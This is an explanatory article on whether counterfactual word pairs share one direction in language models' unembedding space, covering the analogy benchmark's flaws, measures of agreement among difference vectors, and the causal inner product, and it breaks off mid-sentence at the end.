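# Testing whether counterfactual word pairs share one direction in language models

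## What does it mean for word pairs to share one direction?

A language model is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. It does this by arithmetic on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A vector can also be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the idea that concepts such as male/female or singular/plural correspond to directions in that space. If this is true for male/female, the step from the vector for "king" to the vector for "queen" points in the same direction as the step from "man" to "woman", and so does the step for every other male/female pair.

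In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Much of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis, but anyone with access to a model's vectors can check it for concepts that word pairs can illustrate.

### Vectors for words and vectors for contexts

Two kinds of vector matter here. From the input text x, the model computes a *context vector* λ(x) just before it predicts the next token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). For every token y that it could output, the model also stores an *unembedding vector* γ(y). The dot product of the two, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, is the token's score, or logit. The softmax rule then turns scores into probabilities:

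P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / (the sum of exp(λ(x) · γ(y′)) over all tokens y′)

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) ran the experiments in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* on the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and vectors with 4,096 entries each.

The softmax rule gives a concrete meaning to the difference between two unembedding vectors. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king": the denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm leaves

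log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

For a given context vector, the relative probability of "queen" and "king" depends only on the difference between their unembedding vectors, which is the direction from "king" to "queen". Adding the same vector to every unembedding vector would therefore change no probabilities.

Much of the older research concerns *static word embeddings*. These are fixed vectors, one per word, that a program such as word2vec or GloVe learns from which words appear near each other in a large body of text. They are not unembedding vectors, but one can also test whether word pairs share one direction in them.

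Researchers mostly compare directions using *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Whatever the lengths, it is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Its value depends on how angles are measured, and Park and colleagues argue for replacing the standard dot product with the causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently of each other are orthogonal.

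### The exact claim

A *counterfactual pair* consists of two words, or two texts, that differ only in the value of one concept. Park and colleagues think of a concept as something one can change in isolation. Male/female and English/French are separate concepts in this sense because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine"). English/French and English/Russian cannot vary independently, because a word cannot be both French and Russian. The *difference vector* of a pair is its second member's vector minus its first member's, so every pair must follow the same order, such as male first and female second.

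The claim under test is then that there is a single vector v such that, for every counterfactual pair of the concept,

γ(second word) − γ(first word) = α v, with α > 0

The factor α may differ from pair to pair, but it must be positive. Park and colleagues therefore say that all difference vectors lie in the *cone* of v, the set of its positive multiples. Requiring only that they lie on the same line through the origin would be too weak, because "queen" minus "king" could then point in the opposite direction to "woman" minus "man" and still count as agreement.

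Substituting the claim into the equation for "king" and "queen" gives log-odds of α times λ(x) · v, where α is a positive factor specific to the pair. Apart from that factor, the log-odds between the male and female words in every pair would depend on a single number computed from the context, λ(x) · v.

A parallel definition applies to contexts. Take two texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The pair qualifies if the second text makes the target value (here, female) more probable and doesn't change the model's probabilities for any separable concept once the value of the target concept is given. The concept has a direction in context space if the difference between the two context vectors is a positive multiple of one fixed vector for all qualifying pairs. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and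 colleagues, 2024) uses the same two cone definitions, for words and contexts, in its theory of how such directions arise.

Text pairs that meet this condition are hard to find. The condition covers every separable concept, but a writer who changes "he" to "she" controls only the wording. In a text about an English monarch, that change might also make the model more likely to mention certain centuries, because England has had few reigning queens. Park and colleagues therefore used the causal inner product to compute their context directions from the word pairs, instead of collecting text pairs.

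Some word pairs can't be used because the tokenizer splits one of the words. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own, and Park and colleagues left it out of their experiments. Their male/female list has only 11 pairs. Other words are single tokens that also appear as pieces of longer words. The French words "bas" and "est", for example, are also the first pieces of "basalt" and "estuary", and each token has only one vector for all its uses. Park and colleagues could not fix this, and they describe it as a source of a lot of noise.

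### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who call male/female "linear" in a model may mean that a linear classifier can tell male words from female words, that the average of the difference vectors is not zero, or that each pair's difference vector points the same way. Only the third claim, called the cone claim, is tested here.

A classifier can separate male from female words perfectly, and the average difference between paired words can be nonzero, even when the individual differences point in very different directions. In a made-up two-dimensional example, every male word has 0 as its first coordinate and every female word has 1, while the second coordinate varies, so that three pairs have the difference vectors (1, 3), (1, −3) and (1, 0). A classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes no errors, and the average difference is (1, 0), which is not zero. Yet the cosine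 between (1, 3) and (1, −3) is −0.8, so these two differences point in largely opposite directions.

A shared direction does not guarantee a working classifier. Suppose "man" is at 0 on a line, "woman" at 1, "king" at 10 and "queen" at 11. Both pairs differ by 1, but no single threshold separates the male words from the female ones.

Separability is also easy to achieve in a large space. Eleven pairs contain 22 vectors, and in 4,096 dimensions a linear classifier can separate 22 vectors under practically any labelling, including an arbitrary one. A non-zero average is even easier to achieve, since the average of a handful of real vectors is practically never exactly zero.

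The differences between paired words could have a mildly positive cosine simply because the words come from two separate classes. If country names sit in one region of the space and capitals in another, every arrow from a country to a capital runs roughly from the first region to the second. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) point out in *Analogies minus analogy test* that the arrow from France to Beijing may then fit the pattern as well as the arrow from France to Paris.

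Park and colleagues distinguish the shared direction from two other senses of "linear representation". In one, a linear probe can read a concept's value off the context vector. In the other, adding a *steering vector* to the model's internal activations changes the concept in the output. They prove that the exact cone claims imply versions of both. However, the proofs assume exact parallelism and the softmax rule, which joins context and unembedding vectors only at the end of the computation. Lee and colleagues therefore warn against citing the results as support for claims about a model's intermediate layers.

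### Why solving analogies does not settle the matter

Before there were language models, cognitive scientists proposed representing an analogy as a parallelogram, with man, woman, king and queen at its corners (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017, *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*). The idea became famous in computing in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the static word embedding of "man" from that of "king" and adding that of "woman" gives a vector close to that of "queen". This led to a benchmark in which a program gets a pair a, a* and a new word b. It picks the word x with the highest cosine similarity to b + a* − a, and scores a point if x is the expected partner b*.

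The score can be high even when a* − a and b* − b are not parallel, so a high score does not establish that they are. This problem matters more here than whether such linear relations are a good sign of an embedding's quality at all, which Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) were among those who questioned, in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*.

Nearly everyone who runs the test excludes a, a* and b from the possible answers. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this restriction when testing word2vec vectors on 14 categories of analogy. The nearest word to b + a* − a was then b itself in 93% of cases, as when king − man + woman gives "king", and a* in another 5%.

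The rule that stops the solver from answering "king" is not evidence about the geometry of the space, though Linzen grants that a person solving the analogy would not answer "king" either. With the rule in place, he also tested baselines that ignore some or all of the difference vector. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of b was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the difference instead of adding it was right 45% of the time. Over all categories, the standard method scored 0.60 in one of his three spaces, only 0.36 above the nearest-neighbour baseline.

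He then reversed the questions, asking for the city given the state instead of the state given the city. This only flips the sign of the difference vector, so it should not affect a pure test of parallelism. Accuracy on US cities and states fell from 0.69 to 0.17. That might be because many cities map to one state, but accuracy on common capitals, where each country has one, also fell from 0.90 to 0.53.

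Fournier and colleagues show algebraically where the score comes from. Write o₁ for woman − man and o₂ for queen − king. Leaving vector lengths aside, the score of "queen" as an answer is

(king + o₁) · queen = king · queen + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · king

The equality holds because queen = king + o₂. The product king · queen is the *within-pair similarity*, which is high whenever the two words are close, for whatever reason. The product o₁ · o₂ is the similarity of the differences, and it is the only part relevant to whether the pairs share a direction. The remaining part, o₁ · king, does not depend on the answer. In word2vec vectors trained on Google News, Fournier and colleagues found that within-pair similarity was the largest part. The similarity of the differences was positive for every relation they tried, but almost always smaller than the within-pair similarity.

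The same algebra explains why the test returns "king" when "king" is an allowed answer. If all word vectors have length one, "queen" outscores "king" only when o₁ · o₂ is greater than 1 − king · queen. If the two differences are also equally long, this requires a cosine between them of more than 0.5. Fournier and colleagues observed that the differences have similar lengths, and that their average cosine was about 0.3 for grammatical inflections and lower for other types of relation. So the test can also understate how well differences agree. If their cosine were 0.4, which may be well above chance, the literal test would still mostly return "king".

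These measurements come from the *Bigger Analogy Test Set*, or BATS, which Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built because earlier sets covered few relations and covered them unevenly. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations in each of four types:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Inflectional morphology | student : students; follow : followed |
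| Derivational morphology | life : lifeless; argue : argument |
| Lexicographic semantics | sea : water; up : down |
| Encyclopedic semantics | Athens : Greece; actor : actress |

BATS classes male/female as an encyclopedic relation. For the morphological relations, Gladkova and colleagues left out words that a dictionary lists under more than one part of speech, to limit ambiguity. They could not do this for the semantic relations because too few common words would have remained. GloVe vectors solved 80.4% of an older set of analogies but only 28.5% of BATS. A second model, built from word counts, scored no higher than 25% on male/female in any of the seven settings reported for it.

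Fournier and colleagues ran the analogy test on BATS with and without the ban on giving input words as answers. Lifting the ban reduced word2vec's accuracy on inflections from 0.686 to 0.099. Accuracy on encyclopedic relations barely changed, from 0.198 to 0.203, perhaps because several of those pairs share an answer, such as two countries with the same language, and the ban rules out that shared answer.

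BATS has since become a main source of pairs for testing language models. Park and colleagues took the pairs for 18 of their 27 concepts from it and had ChatGPT-4 generate most of the rest. But BATS was made for analogies, and not every relation in it yields strictly counterfactual pairs. "Follow" and "followed" plausibly differ in only one respect, while "fox" and "den" seem to differ in more than one.

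### From an exact claim to a degree

None of this refutes the idea of a shared direction. Fournier and colleagues reject the analogy test but not the hypothesis, and they recommend examining the difference vectors themselves. The exact version of the hypothesis is false, though, because difference vectors in real models are never exactly parallel, and the definition fails if even one pair deviates.

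The difference vectors of word pairs are not exactly parallel, partly because of noise and partly because the words in a pair differ in more than the contrast they were chosen for. For example, the context "In chess, the most powerful piece is the" should favour "queen" over "king". If the difference vectors for "king"/"queen" and "man"/"woman" were exactly parallel, the same context would also have to favour "woman" over "man", and there is little reason to expect that of a good model. Even in the simplified setting in which Jiang and colleagues prove that training aligns the difference vectors, their cosine reaches 1 only in the limit of infinite training.

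Park and colleagues accept that the claim "will only hold approximately" in practice. In a real model, they expect the difference between "king" and "queen" to align with the male/female direction more closely than differences between random words do. This is a much weaker claim than exact parallelism, and it covers anything from nearly parallel differences to slightly aligned ones. A test therefore has to measure how closely the differences align. As Lee and colleagues insist for all claims of this kind, the result is specific to a model, a place in that model, a definition of the concept and a set of pairs.

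## How is agreement among difference vectors measured?

A concept with n counterfactual pairs has n difference vectors, d₁ to dₙ. An agreement measure reduces these vectors to a single number that shows how closely they point in the same direction. Researchers use several such measures, and the same vectors can look well aligned by one and poorly aligned by another.

The cone claim allows a difference vector any positive length. A measure of that claim should therefore compare directions only, and the simplest way to do this is to divide each difference by its own length first:

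uᵢ = dᵢ / |dᵢ|

Four made-up difference vectors will serve as an example throughout:

d₁ = (3, 4, 0, 0, 0)
d₂ = (3, 0, 4, 0, 0)
d₃ = (3, 0, 0, 4, 0)
d₄ = (3, 0, 0, 0, 4)

All four vectors have a 3 in the first entry, and each has a 4 in an entry where the others have 0. Each vector therefore has length √(3² + 4²) = 5.

### The average cosine between pairs

The *mean pairwise cosine*, c, is the average cosine similarity over all combinations of two different pairs:

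c = (the sum of uᵢ · uⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1))

Fournier and colleagues introduced this measure under the name Offset Concentration Score. In the example, the dot product of any two vectors is 3 × 3 = 9 and the product of their lengths is 25. Every cosine is therefore 9/25 = 0.36, so c is also 0.36.

The mean pairwise cosine, c, is 1 if all differences point the same way and 0 if the positive and negative cosines cancel out. With n pairs, c cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), or about −0.02 when n is 50, because many vectors cannot all point away from one another.

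Since c is an average, it doesn't show how much the individual cosines vary. A value of 0.3 could mean that all pairs agree moderately, or that some agree closely while others are at right angles. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) therefore looks at the whole distribution of cosines, which also reveals outliers. Its difference vectors come from the internal activations of a chat model answering multiple-choice questions, but the same formulas apply to unembedding vectors.

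### The length of the average direction

The second measure comes from directional statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with directions, such as those of winds. It is the *mean resultant length*, R:

R = |(u₁ + … + uₙ) / n|

Vectors of length one are points on a sphere, and their average is the points' centre of gravity. *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds* (2024), a review of directional statistics, calls the direction of this centre of gravity the *mean direction* and uses R for the distance between the centre of gravity and the centre of the sphere. R is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0 if they cancel out completely.

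Fournier and colleagues prove that R also equals the average cosine between the individual differences and their mean direction, which serves as the concept direction. No other direction gives a higher average.

This makes R and c two versions of the same information, and the conversion takes only a few lines. The squared length of the sum u₁ + … + uₙ is the sum of all dot products uᵢ · uⱼ. In n of these, a vector meets itself, and the product is 1. The other n(n − 1) products add up to n(n − 1)c, by the definition of c. Dividing everything by n² gives

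R² = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) c

In the example, R² = 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.36 = 0.52, so R is 0.72. For the same four vectors, the average cosine with the mean direction is therefore twice the average cosine between pairs.

One of the two reasons R is higher than c is the term 1/n, which arises because each difference is compared with a direction it helped determine. With 50 pairs and no agreement (c = 0), R is √(1/50), or 0.14. The effect is much larger for short lists. Park and colleagues had between 4 and 63 usable pairs per concept. With c = 0, R would be 0.5 for 4 pairs, 0.30 for the 11 male/female pairs and 0.13 for 63 pairs. An R of 0.4 would correspond to a c of −0.12 for the shortest list and 0.15 for the longest, so one can't compare the R of two concepts without knowing how many pairs each has.

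The other reason applies however many pairs there are. Averaging cancels out much of what the pairs do not share, so each difference lies closer to the average than to the other differences. As the number of pairs grows, R approaches √c, which is larger than c when c is between 0 and 1. Fournier and colleagues found an average c of 0.295 for inflections in word2vec, which corresponds to an R of 0.56 for 50 pairs. With the same number of pairs, a c of only 0.03 gives an R of 0.22. Fournier and colleagues warn that averaging can amplify agreement "in unrealistic ways".

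Converting R back to c removes the effect of 1/n. So does the leave-one-out projection, which compares each difference with a direction computed from all the other pairs.

Park and colleagues computed the concept direction by averaging the differences without first scaling them to length one, and normalised only the result. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which extends the approach to words of several tokens, also uses unscaled differences in its definition. This gives longer differences more influence on the direction. The average cosine with such a direction can equal R, for instance if the differences are all equally long, but can never exceed it.

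A direction computed from unscaled differences equals the average vector of the second words minus the average vector of the first words, so it doesn't depend on how the words are paired. For example, pairing "king" with "woman" and "man" with "queen" would leave the direction unchanged. Braun points out that the cosines between that direction and the individual differences do depend on the pairing. Any evidence that the correct pairing matters must therefore come from the individual differences.

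### Concentration

Statisticians often summarise directions by fitting a *von Mises–Fisher distribution*, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere. Its density at a unit vector x is proportional to exp(κ μ · x), where μ is the mean direction and κ is the *concentration*. If κ is 0, all directions are equally likely. The vectors cluster more tightly around μ as κ increases.

The best-fitting μ is the mean direction defined above. The best-fitting κ solves an equation that sets a ratio of two Bessel functions of κ equal to R; *Mixture of von Mises-Fisher distribution with sparse prototypes* (2022), for example, gives this equation. The only other quantity in it is the number of dimensions. For vectors of the same dimension, κ therefore adds no information beyond R, and comparing sets by either gives similar results, as *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) notes when explaining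 why it uses R for vectors in language models.

κ is hard to interpret across different dimensions. For p dimensions, a standard approximation is κ ≈ R(p − R²)/(1 − R²), so an R of 0.56 corresponds to a κ of about 240 in 300 dimensions and about 3,300 in 4,096. κ also has R's problem with small samples. Fifty mutually orthogonal differences in 4,096 dimensions have no direction in common, yet they give a κ of about 590. c seems the better choice for testing whether word pairs share a direction.

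### What a given value of c means

Suppose that every difference, scaled to length one, consists of a part that all pairs share and a private part. Suppose also that the private parts are at right angles to the shared part and to each other. Then one can write

uᵢ = √c s + √(1 − c) qᵢ

where the shared direction s and the private directions qᵢ all have length one. The dot product of two such vectors is c, because only their shared parts overlap. By Pythagoras, the squared length of uᵢ is c + (1 − c) = 1. So c is the fraction of the squared length that the pairs share. The four example vectors have exactly this form. Their shared part is the first entry, which is 0.6 after scaling, and 0.6² is 0.36.

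The cosine between each difference and the shared direction is √c. If c is 0.3, then 30% of each difference's squared length is shared and 70% is private. Each difference then has a cosine of about 0.55 with the shared direction, an angle of about 57 degrees, and two differences are about 73 degrees apart. The angle with the shared direction would be 45 degrees if c were 0.5, and 30 degrees if c were 0.75.

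The value of c measures how much the pairs share under the assumptions above, which differences in a real model fit only roughly. The parts private to each pair may overlap, for example if the pairs fall into two groups that each have their own direction, and c alone would not reveal this. The shared part is also not necessarily the concept, since it may only reflect that the words come from two separate classes, such as countries and capitals.

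### What chance would produce

A simple baseline for chance agreement is the cosine between two independent, *isotropic* directions, meaning that each is equally likely to point anywhere in the space. If we rotate the coordinate system so that the first unit vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of the second unit vector. That vector has p entries whose squares add up to 1, and since all axes are equivalent, each square is 1/p on average. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√p.

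In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two independent random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. In 300 dimensions, a common size for static word embeddings, the standard deviation is about 0.058. A cosine of 0.05 between two difference vectors is therefore more than three standard deviations from zero in LLaMA-2's space, but less than one in the 300-dimensional space.

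Averaging over many pairs lowers the threshold for beating chance further. Fifty word pairs give 1,225 cosines between their difference vectors, and these cosines are uncorrelated if the directions are isotropic. The standard deviation of their average, c, is therefore 1/64 divided by √1,225, or about 0.0004. A c of 0.05 would be more than 100 standard deviations above zero, yet the common direction would account for only about 5% of the differences' squared length, and each difference would be at an angle of about 77 degrees to it. In a space this large, statistical significance is very weak evidence that a concept has one direction in any useful sense.

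Zero is also too lenient a baseline in many cases. Unembedding vectors don't spread evenly in all directions, so even differences that share no concept may have an average cosine clearly above zero. Random or shuffled pairs from the same model are needed to measure how far above.

### Measures that are sensitive to length

Another natural approach is to ask how far the differences scatter around their average. Let d̄ be the average of the unscaled differences. Their variance, which is the average squared distance from d̄, equals the average of |dᵢ|² minus |d̄|². It grows with the scale of the vectors (doubling every vector quadruples it), so one divides it by the average squared length. The result is the *relative variance*:

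V = 1 − |d̄|² / (the average of |dᵢ|²)

V is 0 if all the differences are identical and 1 if they cancel out. In the example, d̄ is (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has a squared length of 13, and the average squared length of the differences is 25, so V is 1 − 13/25 = 0.48. When all the differences have the same length, V is 1 − R².

V counts unequal lengths as disagreement, but the cone claim only requires the differences to be parallel. Suppose two differences point in exactly the same direction, one with length 1 and the other with length 3. Their average has length 2 and their average squared length is 5, so V is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. By the cone definition these differences agree perfectly, and c and R are both 1.

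Braun used a ratio that avoids this problem, the average length of the differences divided by the length of their average:

M = (the average of |dᵢ|) / |d̄|

M is at least 1, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when added. For the two parallel differences of lengths 1 and 3, M is exactly 1, as it should be. Length still affects M, though, because 1/M is the average cosine between each difference and d̄, weighted by the difference's length.

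With M one can see exactly how the relative variance mixes two things. If k is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average, then

V = 1 − 1 / (M² (1 + k²))

Disagreement in direction raises V through M, and unequal lengths raise it through k. Across 36 sets of questions about an AI assistant's behaviour, Braun found that the spread of the lengths relative to their average hardly differed from set to set. When that relative spread is nearly constant, V and M rank the sets in much the same order, but it may vary more between sets of word pairs.

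Park and colleagues reported the projection of each difference onto the concept direction, which is the cosine multiplied by the length of the difference. A long, poorly aligned difference can therefore have the same projection as a short, well-aligned one. This is a drawback for testing the cone claim, although length does affect the log-odds of the two words.

### The share of the first singular value

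The last measure asks how much of the differences a single line through the origin can capture. For any unit vector w, the sum of (dᵢ · w)² is the part of the total squared length that lies along w. Choose the w that makes this sum as large as possible, and divide:

S = (the largest sum of (dᵢ · w)²) / (the sum of |dᵢ|²)

S is the square of the largest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the differences, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. The differences must be uncentred, because subtracting their average would remove the direction being tested. The centred differences are still useful for finding any further directions.

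In the example, the best line runs along d̄. Each difference has a squared projection of 13 onto it, so S is 52/100 = 0.52. Here S equals R², as it does whenever the differences are equally long and all their pairwise cosines are the same positive number.

Squaring the projections removes their signs, so a difference that points backwards along the line counts as much as one that points forwards. S therefore tests only whether the differences lie along the same line, not whether they point the same way. Statisticians call data without a sign axial. *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (2016), a short review, covers the Watson distribution for axial data alongside the von Mises–Fisher distribution.

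### The example with one vector changed

Two changes to the example show the contrasts. In the first, the fourth difference becomes three times as long, (9, 0, 0, 0, 12), without changing direction. The average is then (4.5, 1, 1, 1, 3), with a squared length of 32.25, while the average squared length of the differences is 75. In the second, the differences have their original lengths, but someone has entered the fourth pair in the wrong order, so d₄ is (−3, 0, 0, 0, −4).

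| Measure | Original | d₄ three times as long | d₄ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine c | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Mean resultant length R | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Mean cosine with the direction of d̄ | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Relative variance V | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Length ratio M | 1.39 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| First singular value share S | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Lengthening d₄ doesn't change the angles between the differences, so c and R stay the same. But V rises as if agreement had worsened, while M falls and S jumps as if it had improved. M and S change this way because the long vector now dominates both the average and the best line. Scaling the differences to length one before computing V, M or S avoids these problems.

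Reversing d₄ leaves three cosines of 0.36 and three of −0.36, so c drops to 0. R is 0.5 rather than 0, because four pairs give 0.5 when c is 0. S does not change, so it would not have revealed the error.

The measure c is the safest of these for comparing concepts with different numbers of pairs. It doesn't depend on vector length, is sensitive to reversed pairs and isn't biased upward when there are few pairs. However, a c from four pairs is much less certain than one from fifty.

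| Measure | Range | Sensitive to length? | Effect of a small n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine c | −1/(n − 1) to 1 | No | More noise, but no built-in bias |
| Mean resultant length R | 0 to 1 | No | Too high; 1/√n when c is 0 |
| Mean cosine with the direction of d̄ | Above −1, up to R | Yes, long differences pull the direction | Usually too high |
| Concentration κ | 0 upwards | No | Too high; also depends on the number of dimensions |
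| Relative variance V | 0 to 1 | Yes, unequal lengths count as disagreement | Too low |
| Length ratio M | 1 upwards | Yes, long differences weigh more | Too low |
| First singular value share S | 1/n to 1, if n is at most the number of dimensions | Yes, long differences weigh more | Too high |

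## Does the answer depend on how angles are measured?

The measures in the previous section all use the standard dot product to define the angle between two vectors. This choice is partly arbitrary for unembedding vectors, because two models can give every word the same probability in every context and still differ in the angle between "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man".

### Why training does not fix the angles

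Let A be an *invertible* matrix, meaning that it may stretch, rotate or shear the space but another matrix can undo its effect. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) with Aγ(y), and every context vector λ(x) with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ(x), where (A⁻¹)ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. Every token then keeps its score:

((A⁻¹)ᵀ λ(x)) · (A γ(y)) = λ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ A γ(y) = λ(x) · γ(y)

For example, we could double the first entry of every unembedding vector and halve the first entry of every context vector. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and the training objective depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so the training loss is also unchanged. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect standard cosines to reflect meaning.

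Any such change preserves exact parallelism. If every difference vector dᵢ equals αᵢv with αᵢ > 0, then Adᵢ = αᵢ(Av), so the new differences are positive multiples of Av. The cone claim is therefore true in all versions of the model or in none.

Approximate parallelism, unlike exact parallelism, depends on how angles are measured. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. *Whitening* rescales the space so that the vectors of the whole vocabulary have variance 1 in every direction. If their variance was 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two, whitening divides each first entry by 3. The differences become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. If the variances were 1 and 9 instead, the differences become (3, 1/3) and (3, −1/3), with a cosine of 0.98.

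If the difference vectors are linearly independent, some invertible linear map makes them all mutually orthogonal and another makes them all nearly parallel. Depending on the map, the mean pairwise cosine of n such vectors can take any value strictly between −1/(n − 1) and 1. The 11 male/female differences in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, but so would be 11 differences between randomly chosen words. A researcher who picked the map after seeing the pairs could make either set appear to share one direction. The way of measuring angles therefore needs a justification that does not come from the pairs being tested.

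### Deriving the causal inner product

An *inner product* is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. It has the form ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The standard dot product, also called the Euclidean inner product, uses the identity matrix for M.

Park and colleagues choose M by requiring separable concepts, such as male/female and English/French, to have orthogonal directions:

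⟨direction of W, direction of Z⟩ = 0 for all separable concepts W and Z

An inner product with this property also links the two kinds of vector. If enough separable concepts exist to span the space, multiplying a concept's unembedding direction by M gives its direction in context space.

In principle, one could estimate thousands of concept directions and search for an M that makes the separable ones orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible, so they make an assumption about the vocabulary instead. They assume that if a token is drawn at random, with every token equally likely, the dot products of its unembedding vector with the context directions of separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, learning that a random word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They use the vocabulary rather than ordinary text because text may contain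 accidental correlations between the two.

The derivation needs d mutually separable concepts in a d-dimensional space, with directions that form a basis. Let these directions be the columns of a matrix G, each scaled to length one under M. The orthogonality requirement is then

GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much their entries vary and how they vary together across the vocabulary. The context directions are the columns of MG. For the scores to be uncorrelated, GᵀMΣMG must be a diagonal matrix, which Park and colleagues write as D⁻¹. Since GᵀM = G⁻¹, this gives

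Σ = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ

If D is the identity matrix, Σ equals GGᵀ, which is M⁻¹. The inner product is then

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Park and colleagues use this form in their experiments, but it does not follow from the theory. D can be any diagonal matrix with positive entries, and they say they have no principle for choosing one. For LLaMA-2, D has 4,096 free diagonal entries. Each entry of D⁻¹ is the variance of the vocabulary's scores on one of the basis concepts, so setting D to the identity treats the scores as varying equally on all these concepts.

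The free matrix matters a great deal for agreement within a concept. Suppose that the two axes in the example above are the directions of two separable concepts, and that the vocabulary has variances 9 and 1 along them. Every M with positive diagonal entries m₁ and m₂ and zeros elsewhere makes the axes orthogonal and satisfies the theorem. The cosine between (3, 1) and (3, −1) is then

(9m₁ − m₂) / (9m₁ + m₂)

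The cosine is 0.8 under the Euclidean inner product (m₁ = m₂ = 1) and 0 under the inverse covariance (m₁ = 1/9, m₂ = 1). Both are causal inner products by Park and colleagues' definition, so the theory's assumptions alone do not determine how well the differences agree.

### Estimating it, and what it does to agreement

The estimate needs only the unembedding matrix. One subtracts the average unembedding vector from every token's vector, computes the covariance matrix Σ from the results and inverts it. Multiplying every vector by Σ^(−1/2), which whitens the space, and then using ordinary cosines gives the same angles.

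The inversion gives the most weight to the directions in which the vocabulary varies least, so errors in those small variances matter most. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) reduces this problem by adding a constant to the variance in every direction before inverting. Increasing the constant moves the result continuously from the original inner product toward the standard dot product, up to scale.

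Vectors from the context side transform by the inverse transpose, so they need the opposite treatment. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, try both multiplying differences between internal activations by Σ^(1/2) and leaving them unchanged. They scale each difference to length one before averaging. Because length also depends on the inner product, the two options generally give different concept directions as well as different angles.

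Whether whitening raises or lowers c depends on where the shared part of the differences lies. Recall the simple model in which a fraction c of each difference's squared length is shared and the rest is private to the pair. Suppose the vocabulary has variance a along the shared direction and variance b along each private direction, with no correlation between these directions. Whitening divides the squared lengths by these variances, so the new value is

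c′ = (c/a) / (c/a + (1 − c)/b)

When c is 0.3, c′ is about 0.10 if the shared direction has four times the variance of the private ones, and about 0.63 if it has a quarter of their variance. So a concept could look like a loose tendency under one inner product and a fairly clear direction under the other, even though the model's predictions are the same.

### The comparison on LLaMA-2 and Gemma

Park and colleagues compared the two inner products on their 27 concepts by plotting the absolute inner product between every pair of concept directions. If an inner product makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal, most of these values should be near zero, and the larger ones should occur between related concepts.

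On LLaMA-2-7B, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under both the causal and Euclidean inner products. The Euclidean result surprised Park and colleagues, but the causal inner product still did better. The direction from frequent to infrequent words had a high Euclidean inner product with many concepts it should be independent of, while its causal inner products with them were much lower. English/French overlapped with French/German and French/Spanish under the causal inner product but not under the Euclidean one.

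That last result is less impressive than it looks, because French words are the second members of the English/French pairs and the first members of the French/German pairs. French vectors therefore enter the two average differences with opposite signs. If the average English, French and German vectors were mutually orthogonal and equally long, this alone would give the two directions a cosine of −0.5.

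On Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, the Euclidean inner product failed to capture the relations between concepts, while the causal inner product still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that LLaMA-2's unembedding vectors may be spread fairly evenly because of their initial values or some side effect of training. They point out that Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, which might give the origin of the space a meaning.

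Jiang and colleagues explain the LLaMA-2 results differently. In their theory, training tends to align a concept's direction in context space with its direction in unembedding space. A concept's context direction should have little effect on the words of an unrelated concept, so its dot product with the unrelated concept's unembedding direction is small. If each concept's two directions coincide, the unembedding directions of unrelated concepts must also be nearly orthogonal.

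The comparison on the two models measures the angles between the average directions of different concepts. It does not show which inner product makes the word pairs within one concept agree more, because a concept's average direction can be orthogonal to all the others even when the differences it averages point in very different directions.

Park and colleagues also checked the assumption behind their inner product. Across LLaMA-2's vocabulary, the scores for male/female and English/French were uncorrelated, while those for two verb inflections were correlated. But this is not independent evidence. If one computes the context directions with Σ⁻¹, the covariance of two concepts' scores is

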